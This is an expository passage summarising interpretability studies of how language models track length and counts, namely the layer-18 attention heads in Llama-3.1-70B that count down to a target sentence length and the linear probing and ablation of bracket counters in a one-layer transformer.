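Researchers have had more success in large models when they start from one behaviour and change the model's internal activity to see what happens. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, writes a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word. The model almost always produces the exact number of words for lengths up to ten, but at 24 words its median error is just under four words.

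Researchers ran a language model on two prompts that asked for sentences of different lengths. They then copied the activity at the word after the number, where the model stores the target length, from the short-sentence prompt into the long-sentence one. The model became much more likely to write the last word where the shorter sentence would have ended. Copying had this effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 but not in later layers, so some part of layer 18 must pass the length on to later words.

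Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Only three heads in layer 18 carried a noticeable signal from the word that held the length. One was most active early in the sentence, one from the middle onwards and one at the end. Their combined output grew smoothly as the end approached.

The model can also infer an unstated length. After two random strings of 30 to 50 characters, it predicts that a third will have the same length. When the researchers replaced the activity at the ends of the first two strings with activity from the ends of strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end after about that many characters.

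These experiments give causal evidence of where the model stores the target length. The evidence for the three heads is weaker because it rests on the size of their outputs. The heads compare the current position with the target, somewhat like the up-up program for Grant and colleagues' task, which stops when two counts are equal. This mechanism is not a counter unit, since nothing falls by a fixed amount at each word. Position and target each lie along a curve in the space of activity, and the curves line up where the two match. Researchers had earlier found the same geometry in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to decide where to break a line of text.

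Dunefsky and colleagues also searched a large collection of text for places where the heads' output resembled a countdown, and found them near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. Here they only observed the activity, so the evidence that the same mechanism works in all these cases is correlational.

Smaller transformers can be tested directly on formal languages. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on strings that mix several kinds of brackets. Each kind must balance, but different kinds may cross, as in `([)]`. Singh describes the memory as a set of stacks, although one counter for each kind is enough to check that the brackets balance.

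Singh trained a linear classifier to predict how many brackets of one kind were open from a transformer's hidden state, then removed the classifier's main direction from that state. With six kinds of brackets, the share of strings on which the transformer got every prediction right fell to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This measure exaggerates the damage because one mistake makes the whole string count as wrong. If each of 30 predictions had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, only 4 percent of strings would be entirely correct.

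Singh changed only the final hidden state, just before the output layer. To predict which brackets may close, that layer needs only to distinguish counts of zero from counts above zero. The experiment is causal evidence that the output depends on this direction, but it does not show that the transformer uses a full count or how it computes one. Singh proposes changing the state earlier in the network as the next step.
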